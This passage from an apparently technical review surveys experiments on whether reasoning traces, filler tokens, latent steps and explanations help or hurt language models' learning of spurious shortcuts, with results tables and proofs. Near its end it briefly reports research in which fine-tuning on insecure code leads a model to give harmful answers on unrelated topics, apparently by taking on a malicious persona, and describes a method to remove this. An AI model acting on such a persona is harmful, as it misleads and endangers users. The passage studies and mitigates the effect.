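| MATH, Gemma-2-9B | 30 | 37 | 32 | 34 |
| GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B | 29 | – | 40 | 38 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 39 | – | 59 | 58 |
| MBPP, Gemma-2-2B | 22 | 28 | 26 | 29 |
| MBPP, Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 45 | 43 | 49 |
| MBPP, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 46 | 45 | 47 |
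| Countdown, Gemma-2-2B | – | – | 16 | 36 |
| Countdown, Llama-3.1-8B | – | – | 21 | 38 |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B | – | – | 18 | 34 |

Training on traces that all ended in wrong answers beat training on correct human solutions in every available comparison. On MATH, however, the human solutions were a weak baseline. Gemma-2-2B scored 17% after training on them, the same as it scored with no fine-tuning and four worked examples in its prompt. On Countdown, which has no human solutions, training on traces with right answers led to scores about twice as high as training on traces with wrong ones.

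Chandra and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that a student model learns more easily from a related model's text because that text is closer to what the student would write itself. The paraphrasing experiment supports this, because accuracy rose in all five comparisons even though the instructions were to keep the solutions correct and add no details. On MATH, Gemma-2-2B's loss at the start of training was lower on model-written solutions with wrong answers (0.58) than on human solutions (0.86).

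The other explanation is that a solution with a wrong answer can have mostly correct steps. The researchers read ten of Gemma's wrong-answer solutions and found only minor problems in six. Four of ten solutions with right answers were fundamentally flawed. One of these, a count of the ways to choose four courses from six under certain conditions, had confused cases and double counting but still reached the correct total of 9.

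To test how much error in the training data a model can tolerate, they then had Gemma write solutions that were wrong throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas. As their share rose from 0% to 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on MATH fell from 23% to 18%, 14%, 12% and 8%. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 12% without worked examples. Judging by the starting loss, the flawed solutions were as close to the model's own style as the correct ones, so a familiar style does not make up for false steps.

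These results agree with the small effects of damaged steps that Liang and colleagues and Yao and colleagues found in pretrained models. Partly wrong traces can still help, while thoroughly wrong ones do harm. But all the tests used standard benchmark problems and compared kinds of trace with each other rather than with bare answers, so we can learn from them which traces raise accuracy but not whether any of them removes a shortcut.

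### Dots in place of steps

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) used filler tokens, such as a row of dots, to test whether extra computation alone could produce the benefit of a reasoning trace. The dots give a model more positions to compute with but no information about the problem.

In the main task, 3SUM, the model is given a list of short digit strings and must determine whether any three of them add up to zero in every position, ignoring carries. For 01, 10, 73 and 27 the answer is yes, because the last three give 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10, and only the final digit counts. A useful trace lists the sum of every pair, which leaves the model only to find a third string that completes one of them. The pair sums don't depend on each other, so the network can compute them all at once. When dots replace the trace, the network can add one pair at each dot in an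 early layer and search for the third string in the next.

The researchers trained four-layer models from scratch on ten million examples. With lists of 12 strings, models that answered immediately reached 66%, near chance, even with five times as much training. Models that first produced dots reached 100%. The extra computation was therefore enough to replace the written trace at test time.

The successful models had seen pair-sum traces in half of their training examples and dots in the other half. Models trained only on dots stayed at about 71% on lists of 14, no better than answering immediately. When the dots were instead mixed with traces in which later steps depended on earlier results, the models made no use of the dots in eight of nine runs. The pair-sum traces evidently taught the models a parallel method that they could then carry out without writing it down.

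Dots also cannot replace every kind of trace. They should not help a model follow a chain of dependent steps that is too long for its layers, because no dot feeds a result into the next. The 3SUM experiment supports the computation explanation, but it used familiar kinds of problems, so it doesn't test whether filler or traces protect against shortcuts.

Early commercial models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 did not benefit from filler, but some newer models do, without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) added dots, numbers or letters between the question and the answer. On short systems of equations, this filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. On questions such as Mozart's age at death plus 93, it raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to 72%.

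Intermediate values could be read from the hidden states at the filler positions. Copying those states from one system of equations into another changed the answer 35% of the time, so the model was using them. The values appeared across the layers in the same order as when the model answered immediately, but with written steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Filler seems to spread out the usual single-pass calculation instead of adding a hidden version of a written derivation.

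The effect of filler varies widely between tasks and models. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Qwen3-235B gained from every type of filler when counting variables and from none on an arithmetic task. On four-digit multiplication, where accuracy was about 91%, filler made of Fibonacci numbers raised it by 1.5 points, but lists of animals or fruits reduced it to nearly zero. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12 points on multiple-choice questions, mostly in smaller models.

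### Steps in the hidden states

Latent reasoning provides the sequential computation that dots lack. In Coconut ("chain of continuous thought"), the model feeds its last layer's hidden state back in as the next input without turning it into a word, so each latent step can build on the one before. An answer-only model with latent steps is therefore close to the control that Wang and colleagues' length experiments lacked, although no one has run it on their tasks.

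Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, trained such models on 385,620 grade-school word problems and on ProntoQA, a set of multi-step deduction questions. In their staged version, training begins with only the first written step replaced by a latent one, and the model still has to predict the rest. Later stages replace more of the written steps until none are left. The table gives best accuracy in percent.

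| Training | Word problems, GPT-2 | Word problems, Llama-3.2-1B | ProntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only, no latent steps | 18.7 | 33.0 | 78.6 |
| Answer-only, with latent steps | 18.3 | 33.8 | 78.6 |
| Latent steps, staged supervision | 31.2 | – | 97.4 |
| Written steps | 43.1 | 60.2 | 80.8 |

Latent steps were almost useless when GPT-2 learned only from final answers, even though it started from weights already trained on written solutions. Chen and colleagues measured how strongly the error in the answer affected each latent step during training, and found that most of the signal reached the first step, leaving little to train the later ones. Requiring a second network to reconstruct the written steps from the latent ones raised GPT-2's accuracy further, to 34.9% with one latent vector per step and 39.1% with two.

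Extra computation alone therefore cannot explain the benefit of step supervision on these tasks, because the answer-only models had the extra computation but did not learn to use it. The written steps mattered as a training signal. On ProntoQA, the model trained on written steps did better when it wrote none than the model that wrote its steps out. Chen and colleagues also suggest that answer-only latent steps encode shortcuts, but they did not identify a wrong rule or test the models on problems where one would fail.

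### Planted cues in latent reasoning

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested specific shortcuts in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with Coconut, which gradually replaces written reasoning steps with latent ones. The written steps were explanations generated by GPT-4o.

Their first cue was the position of the correct option in MMLU, a collection of four-choice exam questions. They rearranged the training set so that option C was correct about 75% of the time, but kept the correct options evenly distributed in the test set. After training, about 70% of the model's wrong answers were C, compared with roughly 30% for a model trained on the original data. If wrong answers were spread evenly across the options, about 25% would be C.

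Overall accuracy fell only slightly, so the model had not learned to answer C every time. It may have chosen C mainly when it didn't know the answer, which would be a sensible guess if the test resembled the training data. Training on bare answers or on written steps might well produce the same habit, but the experiment includes neither for comparison.

The second cue had a much larger effect. Zhang, Tang and colleagues added a passage to each HotpotQA question that was related to the correct answer without stating it. For a question about who the US president is, the passage might mention that Trump recently visited China. A model trained with these passages scored nearly 100% when they pointed to the right answer, 13% when there was no passage, and almost 0% when they pointed to a wrong one. A model trained without them scored slightly above 60% in all three cases.

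Writing out the steps may have limited the model's use of the shortcut. During the first epoch, or pass through the training data, the model still wrote out all its steps. After that epoch, when the passage pointed to a wrong answer, 20% of the model's errors matched that answer. The share was nearly 100% from the second epoch on, when latent steps began to replace written ones. It stayed below 10% for the model trained without the cue.

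Zhang, Tang and colleagues take this as evidence that latent steps encourage shortcuts. But by the end of the second epoch the model had also seen the cue twice as often, so it might have come to rely on the passage even if it had kept writing its steps. The 20% figure also suggests that written steps had not fully prevented the shortcut in the first epoch. Separating the two explanations would require training another model on the same passages for just as long, with written steps throughout.

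In another test, the researchers swapped latent steps between MMLU questions, and Llama 3 8B's accuracy stayed at 61%. When they swapped written steps instead, accuracy fell from 63% to 43%. The latent steps therefore seem to have mattered little to the answers, but these models had learned them on ProntoQA, so the steps may never have become useful for exam questions. Taken with the maze results, the drop with written steps shows that a model can learn to do without relevant steps if its training traces are always irrelevant, but one that normally writes relevant steps depends on their content.

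## Shortcuts hidden in the reasoning traces

Written steps give a model more text, some of which may predict a later step without being part of the correct calculation. Suppose every training list in the subsequence puzzle ends in its largest number. That number can extend any rising selection before it, so its state always equals the final answer. A model trained on traces could learn to copy the last state and ignore the running maximum. For the list 2, 3, 1 it would then answer 1 instead of 2, even if every state in its trace were correct. An answer-only model could not copy the last state, because its text contains no states.

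### Two views of the same calculation

In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang and colleagues compared two models that learn from the same traces but see different parts of them. The traces record the evaluation of nested expressions, with all integer results reduced modulo 10. For add(square(double(2)), 1), the trace looks roughly like this, with words in place of the special markers around each call and answer:

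```
add(square(double(2)), 1)
    call square(double(2))
        call double(2)
            x = 2, answer 4
        x = 4, answer 6
    x = 6, y = 1, answer 7
```

The full-trace model reads everything written so far, as in ordinary step supervision. The recursive model starts each call in a new context that contains only the subproblem to be solved. When the call finishes, a program passes the answer back to the calling context and discards the rest of the work.

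| Subproblem | Values the recursive model can read | Values the full-trace model can read | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| double(2) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| square(double(2)) | 4 | 2, 4 | 6 |
| add(square(double(2)), 1) | 6, 1 | 2, 4, 6, 1 | 7 |

The 4 isn't needed for the final addition, but only the full-trace model still has it in its input. Both models are six-layer transformers trained to predict the same tokens from the same calculations, so the experiment isolates the effect of what each model has in its input.

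On new expressions like those in training, the recursive model needed fewer training examples to reach high accuracy, but the full-trace model caught up. Yang and colleagues also prove that, for a simplified kind of attention, a transformer given the whole trace can simulate the recursive model with only a fixed number of extra layers and a constant factor more parameters.

They then trained both models on traces of up to 595 tokens and tested them on longer ones. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers.

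| Trace length as a multiple of the training limit | Full-trace model | Recursive model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| 1 to 1.25 | 79.0 | 99.3 |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 24.5 | 99.3 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 14.2 | 99.6 |
| 2 to 2.5 | 10.6 | 98.6 |
| 3 to 5 | 10.1 | 92.4 |
| Over 5 | 9.7 | 76.4 |

Beyond twice the training limit, the full-trace model was about as accurate as guessing a digit at random. A shortcut could explain this, but so could the way these networks handle position. They learn a separate set of numbers for each position in the text, so training on short traces leaves the later positions untrained. The full-trace model reaches those positions on longer traces. The recursive model mostly doesn't reach them, because its position count restarts in each context and the longest context in training had only 115 tokens. When the researchers left out expressions that needed a longer context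 than that, its accuracy on the longest traces rose from 76% to 85%.

### Six planted cues

The planted cues provide much better evidence of shortcuts. In one construction, every problem has the form add(square(square(Z)), Y), where Z is a random nested expression with value $z$. For the training problems, Yang and colleagues set

$$Y = (z - z^4) \bmod 10,$$

so the correct answer, $z^4 + Y$, always reduces to $z$. If $z$ is 3, squaring it twice gives 81, which reduces to 1. Y is then 2, and the answer is 1 + 2 = 3. A model can get this right by copying the 3 that it wrote earlier in the trace.

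In the test problems, Y no longer depends on $z$. If $z$ is 3 and Y is 5, the correct answer is 6, but copying $z$ still gives 3. The recursive model cannot copy $z$ because its outer context contains only the result of squaring twice. It cannot recover $z$ from that result, since 1, 3, 7 and 9 all become 1.

The other cues include sums of earlier results and the position of the answer in the trace. Each test used 300 problems, and the table gives percentages.

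| Cue that matches the answer in training | Full-trace, familiar problems | Full-trace, cue broken | Full-trace answers that follow the broken cue | Recursive, cue broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of an inner expression | 100.0 | 7.0 | 92.7 | 87.3 |
| Number used in a call whose result is discarded | 99.7 | 0.3 | 99.3 | 86.0 |
| Sum of the first three results inside Z | 100.0 | 10.3 | 88.0 | 95.7 |
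| Sum of the last three results inside Z | 100.0 | 1.0 | 79.7 | 99.7 |
| Sum of the positions where a result inside Z is 0 | 100.0 | 14.7 | 69.7 | 97.0 |
| Whether the answer's position in the trace is odd or even | 100.0 | 9.7 | 90.3 | 99.7 |

The full-trace model was nearly perfect on familiar problems, so an ordinary test would not have revealed these shortcuts. When the cue no longer matched the correct answer, most of the model's wrong answers were the ones the cue predicted. Longer traces cannot explain this, because the nested expressions generally came from the same distribution in training and test.

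However, each cue matched the answer in every training problem, which made the conditions unusually favourable to shortcut learning. A naturally occurring cue would rarely be this reliable, and the experiment does not measure how reliable a cue has to be before a model depends on it.

The researchers also chose cues that using separate contexts would hide. They excluded variants in which the outer context revealed the hidden value through a one-to-one code, because the recursive model could learn the same shortcut from them. The recursive model's high scores therefore show only that isolation removes cues from outside the current subproblem.

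The comparison also lacked an answer-only model. Such a model might also learn to evaluate Z and stop, since this takes less work than finishing the calculation. The position cue would not be available to it, because a bare answer has no position in a trace. The experiments show that traces can expose shortcuts, but not that training on traces is worse than training on answers alone.

### Why a shorter rule depends on its surroundings

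Yang and colleagues use their description-length definition of a shortcut to prove when a full-trace rule must fail on a subproblem it has already seen. For a trace $x$, let $\Pi(x)$ be the part that the recursive model can read, and suppose this part is enough to determine the correct next token. Let $f$ be a rule that reads whole traces and fits all the training data. Let $g$ be the shortest rule that fits the same data while reading only $\Pi(x)$. The theorem states that

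$$|f| < |g| \quad \Longrightarrow \quad f(\Pi(x)) \ne f(x) \ \text{ for some training trace } x.$$

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose $f$ gave the same output on $\Pi(x)$ as on $x$ for every training trace. Then $f$ would also fit the data given only $\Pi(x)$. But $g$ is the shortest rule that fits the data from $\Pi(x)$ alone, so $f$ could not be shorter than $g$.

Since $f(x)$ is correct, $f(\Pi(x))$ must be wrong. The rule solves a subproblem inside its original trace but fails when given the same subproblem alone. The copying rule, for example, fails because the outer context alone contains no $z$ to copy.

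The theorem does not establish whether a shorter full-trace rule exists for a given task, or whether gradient descent would find it. The condition is also not necessary for failure. The paper gives an example of a rule that depends on its surroundings but is no shorter than $g$.

The paper also points out that the gap in length cannot arise if the training data already include every $\Pi(x)$ as a separate example, because the rule $f$ would then have to be right on those too. This suggests another remedy, which is to train on subproblems both alone and inside larger problems. Doing so would add examples that contradict rules depending on the surroundings, without hiding the surroundings themselves. The experiments do not test this remedy.

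A rule that uses only the current context and is correct on every training context will also be correct when those contexts appear in new problems. It may still fail on contexts that weren't in the training data. This guarantee is probably more useful for single-digit arithmetic, where the same small calculations recur, than for word problems, where they are seldom worded the same way.

*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) describes an earlier, less strict form of isolation called an inductive scratchpad. The model generates each state from only the question and the previous state, and position numbers restart with each state. The question remains visible, so irrelevant parts of it can still mislead the model. Anil and colleagues used stricter masking for parity, which also hid the irrelevant bits of the question.

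### When earlier steps give away later ones

Teacher forcing can cause a different problem. It shows the model the correct earlier steps, which may make the later ones so easy that they no longer teach it what it needs for the first. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, demonstrated this with star graphs, in which several arms lead away from a central node. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives a small example:

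```
4 → 8 → 2 → 7
4 → 9 → 1 → 3
4 → 5 → 10 → 6
```

The model reads the nine edges in random order and has to write the path from 4 to 7. The correct path is 4, 8, 2, 7. During training, it predicts each node from the correct nodes before it.

| Node to predict | Path shown to the model | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | Work back from 7 to 2, then from 2 to 8 |
| 2 | 4, 8 | Find the edge that starts at 8 |
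| 7 | 4, 8, 2 | Find the edge that starts at 2, or copy the goal from the question |

Only the first choice requires a search. The model quickly learns to predict the other nodes by following edges, and those nodes then no longer help it learn to work back from the goal. After training, it picks one of the three arms at random and follows it to the end.

Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues. The name is slightly misleading because following edges is a correct way to continue a correct path. The cheat also isn't a shortcut in the strict sense, because the model fails on new graphs of the same kind as those in training.

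They trained models on 200,000 graphs with random node labels. The table gives the results, in percent, for GPT-2 Large, a pretrained model. The number of nodes per arm includes the centre.

| Training target | 2 arms, 5 nodes | 2 arms, 20 nodes | 5 arms, 5 nodes | 10 arms, 5 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path from the centre | 48.9 | 49.2 | 19.4 | 10.3 |
| First node only | 50.2 | 50.4 | 18.9 | 10.4 |
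| Path in reverse | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.8 |
| Whole path, earlier nodes hidden | 99.9 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 97.8 |

With the ordinary target, the model did no better than choosing an arm at random. To check that it was following edges, the researchers gave it a random first node. On the graphs in the table, it followed that node's arm correctly more than 99% of the time, whether or not the arm led to the goal.

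The second row corresponds to answer-only training, because the first node is the only part of the path that requires a choice. The model did just as badly, so the rest of the path had added no useful supervision, but it hadn't interfered with an otherwise easy prediction either.

Bachmann and Nagarajan's explanation for the difficulty is similar to the argument for parity with unknown positions. With four lookups and ten possible operations for each, gradient descent would have to find the only one of 10,000 combinations that works.

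### Reversing the path and predicting further ahead

Reversing the target removes the difficult choice. The path becomes 7, 2, 8, 4, and the model finds each node by following the only edge that leads into the previous one. The nodes are the same, but each step now gives the model what it needs for the next, so the reversed path is in effect a reasoning trace for the forward path.

The last row of the table shows a remedy that keeps the original order. The model sees identical dummy tokens instead of the earlier nodes, so it has to work out the whole path from the graph. On the graph with five arms, its accuracy rose first for the nodes nearest the goal, which suggests it learned to work backwards. But the method failed on the longest arms, and models trained from scratch solved only the smallest graph or none.

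A less drastic change is to train the model to predict several future tokens at once. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) kept the earlier nodes visible but added a second output that predicts one token further ahead. On graphs with two arms of five nodes, this raised accuracy from 50% to 100% with 500,000 training examples. After training, the model still generated one token at a time.

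They also tested binary trees, where every node before the goal has two branches. Following an edge no longer determines the next node, so the model can't use the cheat. Ordinary training began to work with more data or a larger model, but predicting further ahead still did better in most settings, so its benefit does not come only from preventing the cheat.

Huang and colleagues explain it with a proof for a simplified two-layer transformer. The extra output trains the first layer to find the goal, and the second layer can then look up the node before it. But the proof covers only arms of three nodes, where the first choice is next to the goal and can be found with a single lookup, so it does not show how a network learns a longer search.

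Results on non-graph tasks were mixed. Predicting seven tokens ahead raised accuracy from 10% to 87% on a task of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a formula, but only from 60% to 65% on Countdown. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that several objectives of this kind made models significantly worse at predicting the next token.

### How general the star-graph failure is

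Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that the same problem could affect tasks such as writing stories, where an author has to plan the ending before the beginning. They did not test this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text.

Frydenlund reproduced both the failure and the success of reversed paths, but found that the results depended on the graph's format. All the training runs succeeded when the question came first and the edges of each arm stayed together in order. This is weak evidence that the models had learned to search, because in this format the first node was always the same distance before the goal in the text.

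In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) made several small changes that let models learn the task from shuffled edges. One was to have the training question name a random node on the correct arm instead of always naming the last one. If the question about the path 4, 8, 2, 7 names 2, the model needs only one lookup to find 8. Another was to mix graphs of different sizes.

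These changes still let the model follow edges, so preventing the cheat is not necessary. They all give the model easier versions of the search to learn from. None of the methods worked reliably as the arms became longer or more numerous, but Frydenlund argues that such a fragile failure is unlikely to be as severe in more complex tasks.

Traces that left out the search helped little. In one format, the model first wrote a list pairing each arm's first node with its last, and only 4 of 80 training runs succeeded. The models learned to list the right nodes but not to match them, because the trace omitted the nodes in between.

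*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured how far models can learn to search from answer-only training. The models were trained to name only the first node, on graphs of a single size in each run. A small transformer learned to search arms with three nodes after the centre but not four. The smallest graphs that Bachmann and Nagarajan used had four nodes after the centre in each arm, so their models' complete failure partly reflects the choice of graph sizes.

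Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B could handle arms up to length five. Models trained directly on arms of length six or more never did better than guessing, but some trained on shorter arms could then handle lengths up to eight. The models could therefore carry out longer searches than they could learn through answer-only training.

A model trained to write the search backwards from the goal solved graphs requiring 20 steps after only 20 training updates. The researchers also trained the small transformer on written steps, then gradually removed the steps. Afterwards it could search arms of six nodes without writing anything, at least on graphs with two arms. Extra computation at test time cannot explain this improvement from three nodes to six, so the steps must have helped by giving the network a better training signal.

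Answer-only training can succeed on much longer paths if the model memorizes the graph instead of reading it in each question. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained models on the individual edges of one large star graph and on the first nodes of 75% of its paths. On some graphs, the models then predicted the first node of the remaining paths, which were six to ten steps long, with up to 100% accuracy.

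The models had learned similar internal representations for nodes on the same arm, so they could match the goal to a first node without retracing the path. A task that seems to require many steps may therefore need only a single comparison, depending on how the model stores the information.

### Designing a trace

A good trace lets the model compute each step from information it can easily find. The star graph results show that the order of the steps matters as well as their number. If the model writes a path forwards, it has to do the whole search before it writes the first node, whereas writing the path backwards spreads the search over the steps. The paired lists failed because they left the model too much work between entries.

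The trace should also contain as little as possible that predicts a step without being part of its calculation. Repeating a step's conditions makes them easier to find, but the added text could provide a cue. Hiding other text removes cues but may remove something the step needs. This happened in some of the variants Yang and colleagues excluded, where the recursive model could fail because the outer context lacked the information needed to determine which result to return.

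Where the surrounding text has to stay visible, varying it across the training problems can stop it from predicting the answer. In the subsequence puzzle, for example, many of the training lists should have a longest rising selection that ends before the last number. Copying the last state would then give the wrong answer often enough for training to discourage it.

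## Fine-tuning pretrained models on text with spurious cues

In most of the experiments so far, a program wrote the reasoning traces, so every step was correct unless the researchers had corrupted it. Explanations in ordinary English are less precise, and may leave out the deciding fact or fit the wrong answer just as well. Pretrained models also have knowledge from pretraining, so they may solve a problem without help from the fine-tuning examples, or use a rule that those examples never contained.

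### Explanations before the answer

Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, planted cues in four classification tasks. In one, the model decides whether a social media post is offensive. If every offensive post in the training set mentions a username and no other post does, a model can get all the training answers right by looking for the @ sign.

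Each model was a copy of GPT-3 Davinci, which has 175 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples. All 500 examples with one label contained the cue, and none of the 500 with the other label did. Some models learned to give only the answer. Others learned to write a short explanation first, with human-written explanations as training targets. For example, for the claim that its crack sets the Liberty Bell apart from other famous bells, the explanation is that the bell is famous for the large crack in its side, and the answer is "true".

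The main experiments used four cues: a long text, a first verb in the present tense, a plural first noun, and membership in one of two groups of similar texts found by an algorithm. The researchers then tested the models on 500 examples in which labels and cues had their natural relationship. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the four cues. The last two columns give the correlation between the cue and the model's answers, which is 1 if the answers always match the cue.

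| Task | No planted cue, answer-only | No planted cue, explained | Planted cue, answer-only | Planted cue, explained | Correlation, answer-only | Correlation, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More sensible of two sentences | 97.0 | 95.6 | 91.9 | 91.7 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| True or false claims | 84.2 | 85.0 | 69.1 | 79.1 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 91.6 | 89.2 | 71.4 | 84.4 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
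| Offensive posts | 79.0 | 75.0 | 68.4 | 70.8 | 0.37 | 0.29 |

The averages for offensive posts are calculated here from the four individual results because the printed averages do not match them. The printed average correlation falls from 0.36 to 0.16, which suggests a larger benefit than the individual results do.

This is better evidence for the shortcut explanation than most of the results on synthetic tasks. Without a planted cue, explanations lowered accuracy on three of the four tasks, so they did not improve the model in general. The answer-only models also did well without a cue, so a lack of computation does not explain their errors when a cue was present. Explanations helped mainly when the training answers fitted both the intended rule and a shortcut. In that situation, ruling out the shortcut is nearly the same as giving more information about the intended rule.

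Explanations did not always help. When long posts were the offensive ones in training, accuracy was 50.4% without explanations and 53.4% with them, and the answers still had a correlation of 0.67 with length. The wording of the explanations may be one reason. The sample explanation for an inoffensive post says only that the post does not imply anything offensive. A model could choose between this sentence and its opposite based on the post's length, then give the matching answer.

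The explanations are more specific for the task of judging whether one sentence implies another. For example, one explanation is that the children in a scene must be present for anyone to see them smiling. On this task, the similarity cue reduced the accuracy of the model without explanations from 91.6% to 70.6%, while the model with explanations stayed at 89.2%.

Ludan and colleagues found similar patterns in other model families, and larger models benefited more. Small models sometimes lost accuracy overall, perhaps because they wrote poor explanations. The method also worked with explanations generated by a model, so people do not have to write them.

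### Explanations after the answer

Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, got more mixed results. They fine-tuned six models with 140 to 774 million parameters and used correlations already in the datasets. In SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the model decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The words "sleeping" and "nobody" are common in contradictions, and when the two sentences share most of their words, the second often follows from the first. The researchers tested the models on problems where such associations point to the wrong answer.

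Explanations made the BART and GPT-2 models more robust when there were few training examples. With more examples, up to 100,000, explanations worsened several measures for every model except the larger BART. Results for T5 were mixed at all sizes. On a second task, answering commonsense questions, the effects were less consistent, and most gains on the hard problems were about the size of the statistical error.

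Even the clearest gains were modest. With 1,000 examples, the larger BART model scored 73.8% on the hard sentence pairs when trained on answers only, and adding explanations raised this by 2.0 points, with a standard error of 0.9. A model trained on shuffled explanations, which no longer matched their sentence pairs, scored 2.5 points below the answer-only model, with a standard error of 1.6. The content of the explanations thus seems to have mattered, unlike in the maze experiments with swapped traces. On commonsense questions, explaining why the correct answer was right raised the score on hard problems by 2.2 points, while explaining why the other answers were wrong lowered it by 3.7.

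The most important difference between the two experiments is probably the order of the text. For a question $x$, an answer $y$ and an explanation $z$, the two training losses are

$$\text{explanation first:} \quad -\log p(z \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x, z),$$

$$\text{answer first:} \quad -\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(z \mid x, y).$$

Ross and colleagues put the answer before the explanation because earlier work had found that this order gave better accuracy. The first term of their loss is therefore the answer-only loss, and a shortcut that predicts the answer can make it small. At test time, the model gives its answer before it writes an explanation, so training on explanations can affect the answer only by changing parameters that both parts use. Ross and colleagues also included an answer-only copy of every example, which strengthened the training signal from the answers.

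The cues also differed. A planted cue that fits every training example stays just as reliable as the dataset grows, but natural correlations have exceptions, and 100,000 examples contain many of them. An answer-only model can learn from those exceptions, so explanations add less. This could explain why the benefit disappeared with more data, but not why explanations became harmful.

The models also differ in size. GPT-3 Davinci has more than 200 times as many parameters as the largest model in the earlier experiment, and both groups found that larger models tended to benefit more. With 1,000 examples and a larger BART model, the effect was in the same direction in both experiments, so the results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest.

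These experiments are now mainly of historical interest because their models are several generations old. No one seems to have repeated either comparison on a current model. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) reports that a new method of training on supplied explanations did best on three datasets with strong spurious correlations, but it does not repeat either experiment.

### Training on preferences

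Developers often fine-tune models on preferences as well as on examples to imitate. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* compared supervised fine-tuning with two preference methods. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model to favour the better of two responses, while Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) trains it on individual responses labelled desirable or undesirable. Researchers at Scale AI trained Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on nine datasets, with a spurious pattern in either 10% or 90% of the examples.

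Some patterns were extra words in the correct responses, such as a date. Others restricted the problems, as in one mathematics dataset where every correct answer was between 1 and 5. To get such small answers, the researchers added a step to existing word problems. For example, a problem about baseball cards, whose original answer was 20, ends with an instruction to divide the result by 20.

The preference methods did better than supervised fine-tuning on mathematics at both levels. On questions about documents, supervised fine-tuning usually did better, with accuracies of about 40% to 48%, compared with 30% to 34% for the preference methods. The exception was a dataset in which the preferred response was always that there was no answer. Raising the share of spurious examples from 10% to 90% caused a large drop in accuracy on that dataset, but in other cases accuracy barely changed or rose.

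Stable accuracy is weak evidence that a model ignored the pattern. If all the correct responses contain an unnecessary date, a model can learn to add dates and still answer correctly. The methods also learn from different information, because supervised fine-tuning never uses the rejected responses. The experiment does not compare answers with and without reasoning steps, so it cannot show whether step supervision would make any of these methods more robust.

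### Changing the gradients

A training method can also try to reduce a shortcut's influence directly. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, did this by examining the gradient of each example, which is the direction in which that example pushes the model's parameters. They used two measures:

- $A$ is the cosine similarity between the example's gradient and the gradient on a separate validation set that follows only the intended rule.
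- $R$ is the answer's share of the total gradient size, with the rest coming from the reasoning steps.

An example looks suspicious if $A$ is low or $R$ is high. With the settings used in the main experiments, its score $S$ and training weight $w$ are

$$S = \max(0,\ 0.3 - A) + \max(0,\ R - 0.5), \qquad w = e^{-3S}.$$

If $A$ is −0.1 and $R$ is 0.7, the score is 0.6 and the example gets 17% of its normal weight. The method also removes parts of the gradients of suspicious examples. In answer-only data, $R$ is always 1, so only $A$ differs between examples.

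The tests used three artificial tasks. In the simplest, the model had to decide whether two numbers add up to at least 10, and the shortcut was to check whether the first number was at least 5. The shortcut determined the answer in 70% of the training examples, and the intended rule determined it in the other 30%. On problems where the shortcut gave the wrong answer, ordinary training averaged 19.4% across the three tasks, and the new method averaged 87.9%. Each of the method's two parts scored only about 40% when used alone.

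These are large gains, but the experiment is an unusual test of shortcut learning. If the shortcut determined the labels of 70% of the examples, some labels were wrong. For 7 + 1, the shortcut gives "yes" but the correct answer is "no". Following the shortcut would then be the best way to predict the training label whenever the two rules disagreed. The method could separate the intended rule from the shortcut because it used 500 validation examples that followed the intended rule. None of the eleven methods compared simply added those examples to the training data.

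One step of the method is also questionable. For every example with $A$ below 0.3, it removes the part of the gradient that lies along the validation gradient. This makes sense if $A$ is negative, because that part points opposite to the validation gradient. But if $A$ is 0.2, it removes the part that would have helped on the validation problems. The model had only 3.2 million parameters and no pretraining, so the results are weak evidence about fine-tuning a large language model.

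In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) worked with pretrained models without needing examples free of the correlation. They studied a different problem, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task changes behaviour on unrelated questions. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may start giving harmful answers about other subjects. The researchers suggest that the model learns the malicious persona behind the examples along with the coding task.

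Their method, GRASP, trains the model twice. After the first round, it finds the strongest direction in the changes to each weight matrix, described by two unit vectors $u$ and $v$. It then starts again from the original model and removes this direction from each new gradient $g$:

$$g' = g - \langle g,\, uv^{\top} \rangle\, uv^{\top}.$$

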